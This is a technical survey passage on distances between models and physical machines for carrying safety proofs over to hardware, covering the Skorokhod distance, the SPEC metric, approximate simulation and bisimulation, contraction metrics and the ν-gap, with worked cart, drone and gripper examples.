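### What the Skorokhod distance preserves

The Skorokhod distance compares two signals through a retiming, which stretches and squeezes the time axis without changing the order of events. Deshmukh and colleagues prove a transference theorem for this distance. If the distance between two signals is less than δ and one satisfies a formula, the other satisfies a looser formula with the same operators in the same order. Each comparison is loosened by the most its function can change when each input moves by δ, and time limits are loosened in the same way.

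The proof uses the retiming to map the moments that make the formula true in one signal to moments in the other. The moments stay in the same order, each shifts by less than δ, and the signal values at those moments differ by less than δ. With δ equivalent to 0.1 s, the gripper still closes after the touch and within 0.7 s of it. The extra 0.2 s is 2δ, because the touch may come early and the closing late. A deadline counted from the start of the run loosens by only δ, because retiming never moves the start.

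Preserving the order of events also helps with limits that span several of them. Deshmukh and colleagues use a logic that can store the time of an event for later use. Suppose a robot arm must start braking within 0.1 s of a person entering its work area, and then come to rest within 0.5 s of that entry. With δ equivalent to 0.02 s, these limits become 0.14 and 0.54 s. A formula that restarts the clock at each event would have to split the half second, for instance into 0.1 s to start braking and 0.4 s more to stop. Each part would then loosen by 0.04 s, making the total 0.58 s. With stored times, a limit between two events loosens by 2δ however many other events lie between them. The theorem also covers a limit on the sum of the squares of several delays, which ordinary time windows cannot express. (τ, ε)-closeness gives no comparable guarantee because it doesn't keep the events in order.

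Engineers can also use the theorem to choose a tolerance, by deciding how much they can accept each requirement being weakened. For the aircraft pitch controller, Deshmukh and colleagues started from a settling time of about 2.5 s and accepted 0.5 s more, which set the time scale for their distances. The distance of 0.39 they found for the digital version that acted every 0.3 s is equivalent to 0.195 s or 0.031 rad. If no input produces a larger distance, an angle that settles by 2.5 s in the original would settle by about 2.7 s in the digital version, into a band 0.031 rad wider on each side.

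### Counting only the differences that cause failures

All these distances count every difference in full, even one that takes the machine further from danger. In *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019) propose a distance called SPEC (short for specification-centric) that ignores harmless differences. It applies to tasks in which a system must reach or stay in a target region and avoid obstacles.

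The standard method for such tasks finds the largest gap between model and machine over all environments and all controllers under consideration. It then enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the target by that gap. If the model still succeeds, so does the machine. SPEC replaces the gap with a different number:

1. Consider only controllers that succeed on the model, since nobody would deploy the others.
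2. Run each one on the machine. If the machine succeeds, the score is zero, however different its trajectory was.
3. If the machine fails, the score is the margin that the model had on that run, meaning how close it ever came to an obstacle or to the edge of its target region.
4. SPEC is the largest score over all environments and controllers.

In other words, SPEC is the largest margin with which the model passed a test that the machine failed. Suppose engineers try four controllers on the cart, with these results in metres:

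| Controller | Model's furthest point | Model's margin | Real cart's furthest point | Largest gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.12 |

The largest gap is 0.45 m, so the standard method accepts only controller A. Only D failed on the real cart. The model had a margin of 0.10 m on that run, so SPEC is 0.10 m. Requiring a margin larger than 0.10 m accepts A, B and C.

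Transference follows almost directly from the definition of SPEC. If the machine failed a run on which the model had a margin larger than SPEC, that run would have made SPEC larger. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that no smaller threshold works, provided that a single threshold must work for all environments and that tightening the requirement can only remove controllers from the acceptable set. A smaller threshold would accept the failed run that determined SPEC.

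The paper compares SPEC with the standard gap on three pairs of simulated systems. The fourth column of the table gives the gap when sampling only controllers that succeed on the model.

| Difference between model and system | Requirement | Standard gap | Gap, successful controllers only | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with one wrong parameter | end within 0.5 of a target | 0.43 | not given | 0 |
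| Drone whose model has too little thrust | stay between 0.5 and 2.5 m high | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drone whose model has too much thrust | as above | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

In the linear example, the model wrongly assumes that the command affects a second state variable, which in the real system stays at its target value of zero. This error produces a gap of 0.43 but can't make a successful controller fail. The standard method would still require the model to end within 0.07 of the target. For the drone with the overestimated thrust, a margin of 0.49 m at both the floor and the ceiling leaves a band 1.02 m high, whereas SPEC leaves 1.8 m.

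A fourth experiment used a detailed simulation of a car as the system and a simple steering model as the model. The car had to stay within 0.5 m of the lane's centre for about 6 s while following another vehicle, and it failed in 445 of 2,964 random scenarios. SPEC was 0.34 m, so the model has to stay within 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16 m of the centre. Starting positions were up to 0.2 m off centre, so this limit rules some of them out. Ghosh and colleagues traced the failures to the car's vision software. In one case the vehicle ahead hid a lane marking, and the software identified the left lane as the centre one. Examining the failed runs behind a SPEC value can reveal the fault, and here repairing the software would be better than driving with a larger margin.

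Computing SPEC exactly requires knowing every run on which the machine fails, and anyone who knew that would not need a model. To use SPEC in practice, engineers have to estimate it from a sample of runs. They can then screen new controllers and environments on the model alone. Once one failure has set the score at 0.10, only runs with a model margin above 0.10 can raise it, so later tests can skip the others.

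With 2,964 random runs, the estimate comes with a statistical guarantee that at most 1% of all runs pass the stricter test on the model and then fail on the machine. If only 2% of all runs pass the stricter test, up to half of those could still fail on the machine.

SPEC also applies to only one specification and one set of environments, while engineers can reuse an ordinary distance for new tasks. It doesn't account for behaviour outside the specification, and covering such behaviour was Abbas and colleagues' best reason for comparing trajectories. Qin and colleagues object to another task-specific comparison because two systems can pass it while behaving completely differently, and the same objection applies to SPEC. SPEC seems to be the right tool for deciding whether one proof holds for the machine, but a poor way to decide whether a model is good.

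### What the distance has to cover

A proof about the cart covers every allowed start and every allowed sequence of disturbances, so the distance must also cover all of them, and searching or sampling cannot ensure that it does.

The drone results show that sampling can underestimate a distance. The sampled gap was 0.30 over all controllers but 0.50 over those that succeed on the model. The maximum over all controllers cannot be smaller than the maximum over some of them, so 0.30 must be too low. Ghosh and colleagues explain that controllers that produce large gaps can be rarer among random controllers than among successful ones. Engineers deploy a successful controller, so they need the gap measured on successful controllers rather than random ones.

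The distance must also be measured in closed loop. Suppose the real cart runs away from the centre by 25% per step instead of the modelled 20%, with no other disturbance. When the controller reacts to the cart's actual position, a run from 0.7 m stays within about 0.08 m of the model's. If engineers instead record the model's commands and replay them on the real cart, the difference passes 0.35 m after seven steps and keeps growing. They would wrongly conclude from this test that the margin of 0.3 m is too small.

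Replaying recorded commands can also underestimate how much the machine will differ from the model. A short delay may barely change the response to those commands, yet make a controller that reacts to the response overcorrect repeatedly. Abbas and Fainekos prove that if two components behave similarly, so do the loops containing them, provided a "small-gain" condition holds. This condition requires a balance in how the two sides of each loop constrain each other, and they acknowledge that it is hard to check.

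The same distinction matters for the drone whose model has too little thrust. Ghosh and colleagues argue that SPEC is zero in this case because a stronger drone can do whatever a weaker one can. This is true if the controller reacts to the drone's real height, but a fixed sequence of commands that keeps the weak drone just below the ceiling would make the strong one hit it.

Finally, the distance must refer to the quantities in the specification. The two bouncing balls never differ by more than 10 cm in height, but that bound can't establish whether the real ball obeys a speed limit. Sensors cause a subtler version of this problem. When the simulated car's vision software picked the wrong lane, its estimate of the car's position could look good while the car was leaving its lane. A distance computed from that estimate would have been small, and the proof would have seemed to carry over. Engineers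 need an independent measurement of the car's actual position.

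## Approximate simulation and bisimulation between two systems

Computer scientists can get an upper bound on δ, which searching and sampling can't provide, without examining whole trajectories. They show that two systems in matching states can always move to matching states next, so by induction the match lasts forever.

### Matching one move at a time

Take a gripper that closes on a part and then either holds it or drops it. The output is the force on its fingers, read once per step. The model and the machine work slightly differently:

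| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A (0 N) | B (2 N) | from B: C (5 N, held) or D (0 N, dropped) |
| Machine | P (0 N) | Q (2 N) or R (2 N) | from Q: S (5 N, held); from R: T (0 N, dropped) |

After contact, more than one outcome is still possible in the model, but in the machine the way the part sits in the fingers has already determined the outcome, although the force is 2 N either way.

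A simulation relation is a list of pairs of states, one from each system, with two properties. The states in a pair have the same output. And whenever the first system moves from its state in a pair, the second has a move that leads to another pair on the list. If every starting state of the first system also has a partner among the starting states of the second, the second system simulates the first. (This has nothing to do with running a computer simulation.)

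The model simulates the machine through the relation that pairs P with A, Q and R with B, S with C, and T with D. The machine does not simulate the model. When the model moves to B, the machine must move to Q or R. From B the model can either hold or drop the part, but the machine can't drop it from Q or hold it from R. A bisimulation is a single relation that is a simulation in both directions, so these two systems have none, even though they produce the same two sequences of readings.

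A safety proof needs only the direction that holds here, which gives worst-case containment: the model can produce every sequence of readings that the machine can. Containment can hold even without a simulation relation, but checking it directly is much harder. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, note that checking a simulation relation between finite systems takes polynomial time, whereas comparing all their output sequences is computationally demanding, and infeasible for most infinite systems.

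Like hybrid input-output conformance, exact simulation requires outputs to match exactly, which makes it useless for physical measurements. If the model predicts 2.00 N, a reading of 2.01 N rules out a pair of states just as a reading of 200 N would.

### Allowing an error of ε

Girard and Pappas change only the first property. In an ε-approximate simulation relation, the outputs of paired states may differ by up to ε, but the second system must still be able to match each move of the first so that they reach another pair. An ε-approximate bisimulation requires this matching in both directions. The tolerance does not grow with time, so the outputs of the two matched trajectories never differ by more than ε. Engineers can use this ε as the δ they subtract from the margin.

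The smallest ε that works is a distance between the systems. Girard and Pappas define four such distances, each at least as large as the one before it:

| Distance | What has to match within ε | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | the outputs that each system can ever produce | 0 N |
| Language | whole sequences of outputs | 0 N |
| Simulation | every move of the machine | 0 N |
| Bisimulation | every move of either system | 5 N |

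The reachability distance would be enough for safety, but nobody can compute it exactly for most systems with infinitely many states, so engineers bound one of the larger distances and accept a looser result. It can be much looser. In the gripper example, the bisimulation distance is 5 N, which is as large as any force in the example. For deterministic systems the last three distances are equal, so matching moves gives as tight a bound as matching sequences.

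### A function that never increases

Girard and Pappas treat the calculation as a game in which one player moves the first system to drive the outputs apart and the other responds by moving the second system to keep them together. For finite systems, repeated updating computes the game's value in finitely many steps. For infinite systems, the updating may never finish, so they look for a function that bounds the value from above.

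A simulation function V assigns a non-negative number to each pair of states (x, z) such that

1. V(x, z) is at least the distance between the two outputs;
2. for every move of the first system, the second has a reply after which V is no larger than before.

Suppose V starts at 0.1. It stays at or below 0.1 after every move and reply. The outputs can never be further apart than V, so they always stay within 0.1 of each other. To cover every start, engineers take the worst starting state of the first system and the best available partner for it. A bisimulation function satisfies the second condition in both directions. The idea resembles a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that control engineers use to prove that a system settles down.

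Here is one for a small vehicle coasting after its motor switches off. Its speed is s, in m/s. The leftover thrust p, expressed as the acceleration it causes, fades quickly:

s′ = −s + p,  p′ = −4p.

The prime marks a rate of change per second. The reduced model ignores the thrust and has a single state, z′ = −z, which starts at the vehicle's speed. The error e = s − z then obeys e′ = −e + p. Try

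V = √(e² + c·p²).

This is never smaller than |e|, so the first condition holds for any c ≥ 0. For the second, the rate of change of V² is

2e(−e + p) + 2cp(−4p) = −2e² + 2ep − 8cp².

With c = 1/16 this equals −2(e − p/2)², which is never positive, so V never increases. With any smaller c, V would increase for some values of e and p. At the start, e = 0 and V = |p|/4, so if the leftover thrust is at most 0.4 m/s², the vehicle and the reduced model never differ by more than 0.1 m/s.

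| Time (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error (m/s) | 0 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| V (m/s) | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.018 |

The error peaks at 0.063 m/s, so the guaranteed bound is nearly 60% too high, but it took only one line of algebra to derive and holds for all time.

For larger linear systems, software does the algebra. In *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems* (2005), Girard and Pappas stack the states of both systems in one vector x, with x′ = Ax and output difference Cx, and look for V = √(xᵀMx). The two conditions become

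M ≥ CᵀC and AᵀM + MA ≤ 0,

where M ≥ CᵀC means that xᵀMx is at least xᵀCᵀCx for every x. Standard optimisation programs can find such an M.

The 2007 paper applies this to a system with 100 state variables, six of them belonging to its unstable part. A reduced model with only those six was too inaccurate to prove safety, but one with ten variables succeeded. Computing the reachable set of the full system took 51 seconds on a PC of the time. The ten-variable version took about 4 seconds, including the time to compute the bisimulation function and the error bound.

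Disturbances leave an error that never dies out. Girard and Pappas cover it with the constant α in V = max(α, √(xᵀMx)). Their example compares x′ = −x + u, where u can be anything between 0 and 1, with z′ = −z. A steady u = 1 pushes x towards 1 while z goes to 0, so no bound below 1 is possible. V = max(|x − z|, 1) gives a bound of 1 when x and z start within 1 of each other.

They also prove that any two stable linear systems with bounded disturbances and bounded starting sets have a bisimulation function. This guarantee is weak because it also covers unrelated systems, with an ε too large to be useful. If the uncontrolled cart is unstable and runs away slightly faster than its model, the gap between them grows without limit and no finite V exists. For unstable linear systems, the method requires the unstable parts to match exactly, and those of real hardware never match the model's exactly.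 The comparison must therefore include a controller when the machine is unstable.

### Moving a controller from the model to the machine

Engineers often design a controller on a simple model and then need commands for the real machine. Ordinary simulation isn't enough for this, because it requires only that the target system have some move that matches the model's, and that move might depend on a favorable gust of wind.

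Alternating simulation treats commands and disturbances separately. In the ε-approximate version, paired states have outputs within ε of each other. For every command on the model, there is also a command on the target system such that, whatever disturbance follows, the model has a transition to a state paired with the target system's new state. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) explains that engineers can use such a relation to translate a controller for the model into one for the target system. The interface function is the formula that converts the model's command into the target system's command.

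Suppose the modelled cart follows x̂⁺ = 1.2x̂ + û and the real one x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.14. Take the interface

u = û − 1.2(x − x̂).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x⁺ − x̂⁺ = w. Whatever û the plan contains, a real cart that starts within 0.14 m of the modelled one stays within 0.14 m of it. A plan that keeps the modelled cart within 0.8 m of the centre therefore keeps the real one within 0.94 m. The plant is unstable, but the feedback in the interface stops the gap from growing.

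The interface needs an accurate measurement of x and some spare motor power. Correcting a gap of 0.14 m takes an extra command of up to 1.2 × 0.14 = 0.168, so a plan that already uses the motor's full range leaves no room for the correction. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) deals with such input limits and describes the existing conditions for refining controllers as so conservative that they limit performance.

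An interface can also transfer safety arguments from one system to the other. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) combines an interface with control barrier functions, which are positive inside a safe region and which a controller must keep nonnegative.

### Late replies and feedback

All of these relations compare the two systems at the same instant, so they also fail for the ball that drops 0.01 s late. Space-time approximate simulation, an earlier idea that Abbas and Fainekos adopt, lets the reply last up to τ longer or shorter than the move it answers. They prove that two systems related in this way are (τ, ε)-close, provided that the timing errors, each at most τ per step, never accumulate to more than τ during the run. This condition is demanding, because a machine whose clock runs 1% slow is 0.01 s late after one second and 1 s late after 100 s.

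They then ask whether closeness still holds under feedback. Girard and Pappas had shown that it holds when two systems run side by side and react to common events, but there neither system's output is the other's input. In a feedback loop, the inputs used to match a system to its model can no longer be chosen freely. Suppose a sluggish motor can match its model only if each command lasts 0.01 s longer. The longer command is allowed when the motor is considered alone, but in the loop the controller sets how long each command lasts.

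The small-gain theorem of Abbas and Fainekos weighs two restrictions against each other. The new loop restricts the available replies, which makes the best one worse. The original loop restricts the moves that need a reply, which removes some of the hardest. A function γ, with γ(x) ≤ x, measures the first effect, a function g, with g(x) ≥ x, measures the second, and the condition is

g(γ(x)) ≥ x for all x.

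For example, if feedback doubles the smallest error that a reply can achieve, the moves that the original loop rules out must have been bad enough to double the largest error. If this and some technical conditions hold, and the combined function is the larger of the two components' functions, the new loop is as close to the original as the worse of its two components.

Abbas and Fainekos offer a simpler test in which γ multiplies x by the smallest value of V divided by its largest. That ratio is zero whenever some pair of states matches perfectly, and the condition then fails, so the test would reject even the V of the coasting vehicle. Their proof also seems to have a gap. They choose the best reply for the plant and the best reply for the controller separately, then treat the two as one joint reply. But the loop ties the two together, so the reply that suits the plant may be a bad one for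 the controller. The step is sound if the loop allows only one reply, but I would not rely on the theorem beyond that case without a repaired proof.

### Systems with random behaviour

A system that responds randomly has a probability of moving to each state instead of a fixed list of moves. Approximate probabilistic bisimulation bounds the mismatch between these probabilities in two systems. Lützow and colleagues cite a proof that two systems related this way also have approximately equal probabilities of producing whole output sequences. But the errors build up with each step. If the two systems can disagree with probability 0.001 at each step, the probability that they disagree somewhere in 100 steps can reach nearly 10%.

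A stochastic simulation function avoids this by requiring only that V does not increase on average. By a standard theorem, the probability that V ever reaches a given level is then at most its starting value divided by that level. If V starts at 0.05, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 5%, however long the run. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) also covers a weaker condition that lets V rise by a constant amount per step, but then the guarantee holds only for a fixed time.

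### Learning the function without equations

Every calculation so far used equations for both systems. For example, to show that V never increases for the coasting vehicle, we needed to know that its thrust obeys p′ = −4p. We have no such equation for hardware, only the steps we have observed it take.

The calculation also required p itself. A speedometer gives the same reading for two vehicles moving at 1 m/s, one with no thrust and one with a thrust of 0.4 m/s², but V is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. According to Lützow and colleagues, methods that learn simulation relations from data typically require measurements of the full state, and most divide the state space into a finite number of cells. Their method instead enlarges the model's uncertainty until the model can reproduce every recorded state and output.

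Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, train two neural networks, one for V and one for the interface function. They call the system with the existing controller the source and the other the target. The procedure is:

1. Lay a grid over all pairs of source and target states, and another over the source's commands.
2. For each pair and command, run both systems for one step with many random disturbances.
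3. Train the networks until, at every grid point, V exceeds the output gap by a safety margin and falls on average by another.
4. Use the Lipschitz constants of the systems and networks to check that the margins cover the gaps in the grid. If they don't, continue training.

Training is not certain to succeed, but if it does, the guarantee is meant to hold for any controller designed on the source, even if no one has specified what that controller should achieve. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (2024), an earlier version for systems without randomness, trains V to classify whether two states match, because the usual kind of V had caused numerical instability.

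One of the four case studies from 2025 used a vehicle model with three state variables as the source and one with five as the target. The source's controller steered the vehicle around obstacles to a goal. The calculation established, with 99% confidence, a probability of at least 0.9287 that the two outputs never differ by more than 1. In 10,000 simulated runs, the difference exceeded 1 in 52, or about 0.5%, well below the 7% that the bound allows.

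The runs are better evidence than the bound, because the conditions as printed can't all hold. They require V to fall on average by more than a fixed amount η from every grid point. V can't fall that far from the grid point where it is lowest, because it can be lower only between grid points, and another condition limits that difference to η. A corrected version would have to drop the requirement where the two systems already agree closely, and adjust the bound to account for this.

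Even with that fixed, the method would be hard to use on hardware. The vehicle example has eight state variables in total, so ten grid values for each would make 100 million pairs of states, before counting commands and disturbances. A simulator can start from any state, but a real vehicle would have to be brought to each one at the right speed and angle. Nadali and colleagues assume black-box access to both systems and known Lipschitz constants. They suggest estimating unknown constants from samples, but an estimate can miss a place where the machine's behavior changes abruptly, such as the cart's bad rail joint. They tested the method only on simulated systems.

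Other recent work reduces the number of states to compare. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) groups sampled states that behave alike into clusters. A logic solver then looks for a separate tolerance for each cluster, so the abstraction can be precise in one region and coarse in another. At this learning stage, the conditions hold only at the sampled states. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses a neural network to compress the state to a few numbers and divides this smaller space into cells. Compression can put a safe and an unsafe state in the same cell, so the simulation relation holds only with a stated probability.

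For some machines, monotonicity could replace the Lipschitz constants. In a monotone system, starting higher or pushing harder never makes a later state lower. Heating a room is roughly like this. One recorded run is then an upper bound on every run that starts lower and gets less heat, as long as the disturbances are no larger. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) defines a one-sided approximate simulation for such systems, in which the first system's output may exceed the second's by at most ε but may be lower by any amount. That is enough to transfer an upper limit on temperature. But most robots are not monotone, since pushing a swinging arm harder can make it come back sooner.

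## How model error grows inside a feedback loop

A machine that departs from its model by a few millimetres per step may end up centimetres or metres away from the prediction, depending on whether the loop shrinks or magnifies each error. If engineers know the largest error in a single step, they can calculate how far the machine's trajectory can drift from the model's.

### Adding up one-step errors

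The one-step error is the difference between the machine's next state and the model's prediction from the same state and command. Let δ now be the largest one-step error, and let e be the gap between the machine's trajectory and the model's. The margin has to exceed e.

Suppose the real cart behaves like the verified model except for an extra error d, never larger than δ, at every step. With the same gusts w acting on both,

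model: x̂⁺ = 0.8x̂ + w
machine: x⁺ = 0.8x + w + d.

Subtracting gives x⁺ − x̂⁺ = 0.8(x − x̂) + d. The loop shrinks the old gap to 80% of its size, and the new error adds at most δ. More generally, if one step of the closed loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, then

e⁺ ≤ λe + δ.

If both trajectories start from the same state, the gap after k steps is at most

δ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ⁻¹) = δ(1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ).

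For λ below 1, this stays below δ/(1 − λ), which is 5δ for the cart. A margin of 0.3 m therefore allows a one-step error of up to 0.06 m. As a check, an error of 0.06 m on top of gusts of 0.14 m pushes the cart by at most 0.20 m per step, so a cart that starts a step less than 1 m from the centre ends it less than 0.8 × 1 + 0.20 = 1 m away. With any larger error, a steady push in one direction eventually takes the cart past the limit.

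The table gives the largest possible gap as a multiple of δ.

| Steps | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.98 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 16.6 | 187 |
| No limit | 5 | 50 | infinite |

The middle column is for a gentler controller, u = −0.22x. If the gusts are also weaker, at most 0.014 m, this controller keeps the modelled cart within 0.7 m as well, so its proof has the same 0.3 m margin. But the new loop tolerates a one-step error of only 0.3/50 = 0.006 m, a tenth of what the original loop tolerates, so the margin alone doesn't show how much model error is acceptable.

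The last column shows the cart in open loop, where it follows a recorded list of commands and nothing corrects its position. To keep the gap below 0.3 m for 20 steps, the one-step error would have to stay under about 1.6 mm. Shorter runs allow larger errors, and over four steps the original closed loop tolerates 0.10 m.

Sensor errors also add to δ. If the cart misreads its position by 0.01 m, the controller's command is off by 0.004 m, which uses up part of the 0.06 m. A difference e₀ between the starting positions adds λᵏe₀ to the gap, and this term fades quickly in the cart's closed loop.

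### Contraction

With several state variables, λ depends on how we measure distance. Take a loop in which the gaps in position p and speed v between two runs obey p⁺ = 0.8p + v and v⁺ = 0.8v. Both gaps eventually vanish, but a gap in speed first creates one in position:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in position | 0 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Gap in speed | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
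| Ordinary distance | 1 | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| Position gap + 10 × speed gap | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.04 | 6.14 |

The ordinary distance, √(p² + v²), doubles before it falls, so its λ is above 1 and the recursion gives unlimited growth. The weighted sum in the last row shrinks by at least 10% at every step, whatever the starting gaps.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, call a closed loop x⁺ = f(x) contracting if there is some distance d and some number ρ below 1 such that

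d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ρ·d(x, y)

for all x and y in a region that the system never leaves. The error recursion then works with ρ in place of λ, provided that δ and the gap are both measured with d. Converting back to ordinary units can be expensive. In the example, one-step errors of up to δ in speed alone give a weighted sum of at most 100δ, so the position gap is also at most 100δ. The true worst case is 25δ, and no other choice of weight brings the bound below 100δ.

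Contraction implies incremental stability, meaning that any two runs with the same inputs approach each other. Ordinary stability requires only that runs approach a resting point. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may always reach its goal, but two runs that start a millimetre apart may go round different sides. A tiny model error can therefore send the machine round the opposite side from the simulated run.

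For nonlinear systems, the most useful way to measure distance often varies with the state. A matrix M(x) gives a small displacement v at state x the length √(vᵀM(x)v), and the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them. Li and colleagues represent M by a neural network. They first verify that the closed loop never leaves a certain region, then that one step shrinks the distance between any two sufficiently close states in it. Any path can be divided into short pieces, so the whole path shrinks too. Older tests needed the derivative of the closed loop, which doesn't exist everywhere for the many networks built from ReLU units, because a ReLU's output has a kink at zero. The new test needs no derivatives, and it gave the first formally verified contraction metric for a pendulum under a neural controller.

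In continuous time, contraction at rate c means that the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), and if errors enter at a rate of at most δ, the gap stays below δ/c. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a metric together for a quadrotor model with ten state variables in under ten minutes. Their program covers a whole region by checking 1,024 matrices, where the obvious method would need more than 10³⁰. The way the condition is written also affects whether the proof succeeds. In one small example, a quantity must never be positive, and two algebraically equal formulas for it give upper bounds of 1.5 and 0, so only the second proves contraction. The first bound is too high because the calculation treats each appearance of the same variable as a separate variable, which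 also made the crude program overestimate the cart's reachable set.

Treating the closed loop as a single system also avoids the small-gain condition that Abbas and Fainekos found hard to check. But contraction usually holds only in part of the state space, and the machine has to stay in that part.

Suppose the cart's motor can't deliver commands larger than 0.3. Commands in the model never exceed 0.28, so the proof and its margin of 0.3 m are unaffected. Beyond 0.75 m, however, the controller's commands exceed the motor's limit, and gaps grow by 20% per step instead of shrinking. A one-step error of 0.02 m can now carry the cart past 0.75 m and, 13 steps after the start, out of the safe zone. The tolerated error falls from 0.06 m to 0.01 m. To use the recursion safely, engineers must check that the model's reachable set, enlarged by the largest gap, fits inside the region where the loop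 contracts.

### How steep the neural controller is

A network's Lipschitz constant L_π is the most its command can change per unit change in the state. If the plant model's next state changes by at most L_x per unit of state and L_u per unit of command, then

λ ≤ L_x + L_u·L_π.

For the cart this gives 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is useless because the formula adds the controller's effect to the plant's even though the two oppose each other. We need the signed slope of the whole loop instead. If a network's slope lies between −0.6 and −0.3 everywhere, the closed loop's slope lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so λ is 0.9 and the gap stays below 10δ. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) does this for several variables by splitting the contraction condition into a plant part and a controller part and bounding the network's derivatives over boxes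 of states.

Bounds based on signed slopes can still be too pessimistic. Suppose training produces the controller −0.4x + 0.01 sin(100x), which stays within 0.01 m of the intended −0.4x. The ripple is so steep that the closed loop's slope reaches 1.8, so the recursion gives no guarantee. But we can treat the ripple as another disturbance. The limit on the total disturbance is 0.20 m per step, which leaves 0.20 − 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.05 m for errors in the plant model. A network with a large Lipschitz constant can therefore be safe, as long as it stays close to a gentle controller.

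*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a neural network to replace a predictive controller, which is slow to run because it solves a planning problem at every step. The method first designs a predictive controller that can withstand command errors up to a chosen size, then trains the network to imitate it within that bound. The safety guarantee still holds as long as the network's error stays within the bound along the trajectory. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) also replaces a controller with a network and notes that stronger error bounds are available when the original loop is contracting. In both papers, the network's error uses up tolerance that the physical machine may need.

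Steepness also matters in neural plant models. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out that a deeper or wider network may predict the plant more accurately but also have larger Lipschitz constants, which make the paper's adaptive controller less tolerant of model error. The paper leaves open how large this effect is.

### Plants that look alike until the loop closes

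Replaying recorded commands can make a model look better or worse than it will be under feedback, as three linear plants show. Control engineers describe such plants by transfer functions, in which s stands for taking a derivative, so 100/(s + 1) is shorthand for y′ = −y + 100u. The feedback is u = r − y, where r is the desired output, and r = 1 in the test.

| Plant | Response to a constant command of 1, without feedback | Output with feedback |
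|---|---|---|
| 100/(s + 1) | rises to 100 | settles at 0.990 |
| 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | rises to 100, slightly later | oscillates ever more widely |
| 100/(s − 1) | grows without limit | settles at 1.010 |

Without feedback, the first two outputs never differ by more than 4.5 as they rise to 100, because the second plant only adds two lags of 0.025 s each. With feedback, the first plant responds in about 0.01 s, so those lags are long by comparison. With the second plant, the controller therefore reacts to an out-of-date output and overcorrects. The output oscillates about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second.

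Feedback makes the first and third plants almost the same, even though the third is unstable without it. The first becomes y′ = −101y + 100r and the third becomes y′ = −99y + 100r.

This is consistent with the error recursion, which needs a δ that holds for every command the loop can produce. The lags hardly matter while the command is constant, but they cause large errors when it changes quickly, as it does under fast feedback. A δ measured with slow test commands is therefore too small.

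### The gap and ν-gap metrics

For linear systems, control theorists have distances designed to predict behaviour under feedback. The simplest case is a plant that multiplies its input by k. Its input–output pairs (u, ku) form a line with slope k, and the distance between two such plants is the sine of the angle between their lines:

|k₁ − k₂| / √((1 + k₁²)(1 + k₂²)).

Gains of 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart, while gains of 100 and 200 are only 0.005 apart. These distances reflect how much the outputs differ under the feedback u = r − y. Gains of 1 and 2 produce outputs of 0.50 and 0.67, while gains of 100 and 200 produce 0.990 and 0.995.

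A real plant responds over time, so its "line" becomes its graph, the set of all input–output pairs in which both signals have finite energy. As Renganathan (2025) explains in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, the gap metric measures how misaligned the two graphs are. The gap is the largest distance from any unit-size pair in one graph to the closest pair in the other, measured in whichever direction gives the larger value. It lies between 0 and 1.

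Glenn Vinnicombe's ν-gap (nu-gap) is easier to calculate. A linear plant turns a sine wave of frequency ω into another sine wave, and the complex number P(iω) records the change in size and timing. The ν-gap applies the formula for the lines at every frequency and takes the largest value:

δ_ν(P₁, P₂) = sup over ω of |P₁(iω) − P₂(iω)| / √((1 + |P₁(iω)|²)(1 + |P₂(iω)|²)).

The formula gives the ν-gap only if 1 + P₁(s)P₁(−s) and 1 + P₂(s)P₁(−s) have the same number of zeros with positive real part. Otherwise the ν-gap is 1. Without this condition, the ν-gap between 0.1/(s + 1) and 0.1/(s − 1) would be about 0.2, even though feedback with u = r − y is too weak to stabilize the second plant. This pair fails the condition, so its ν-gap is 1.

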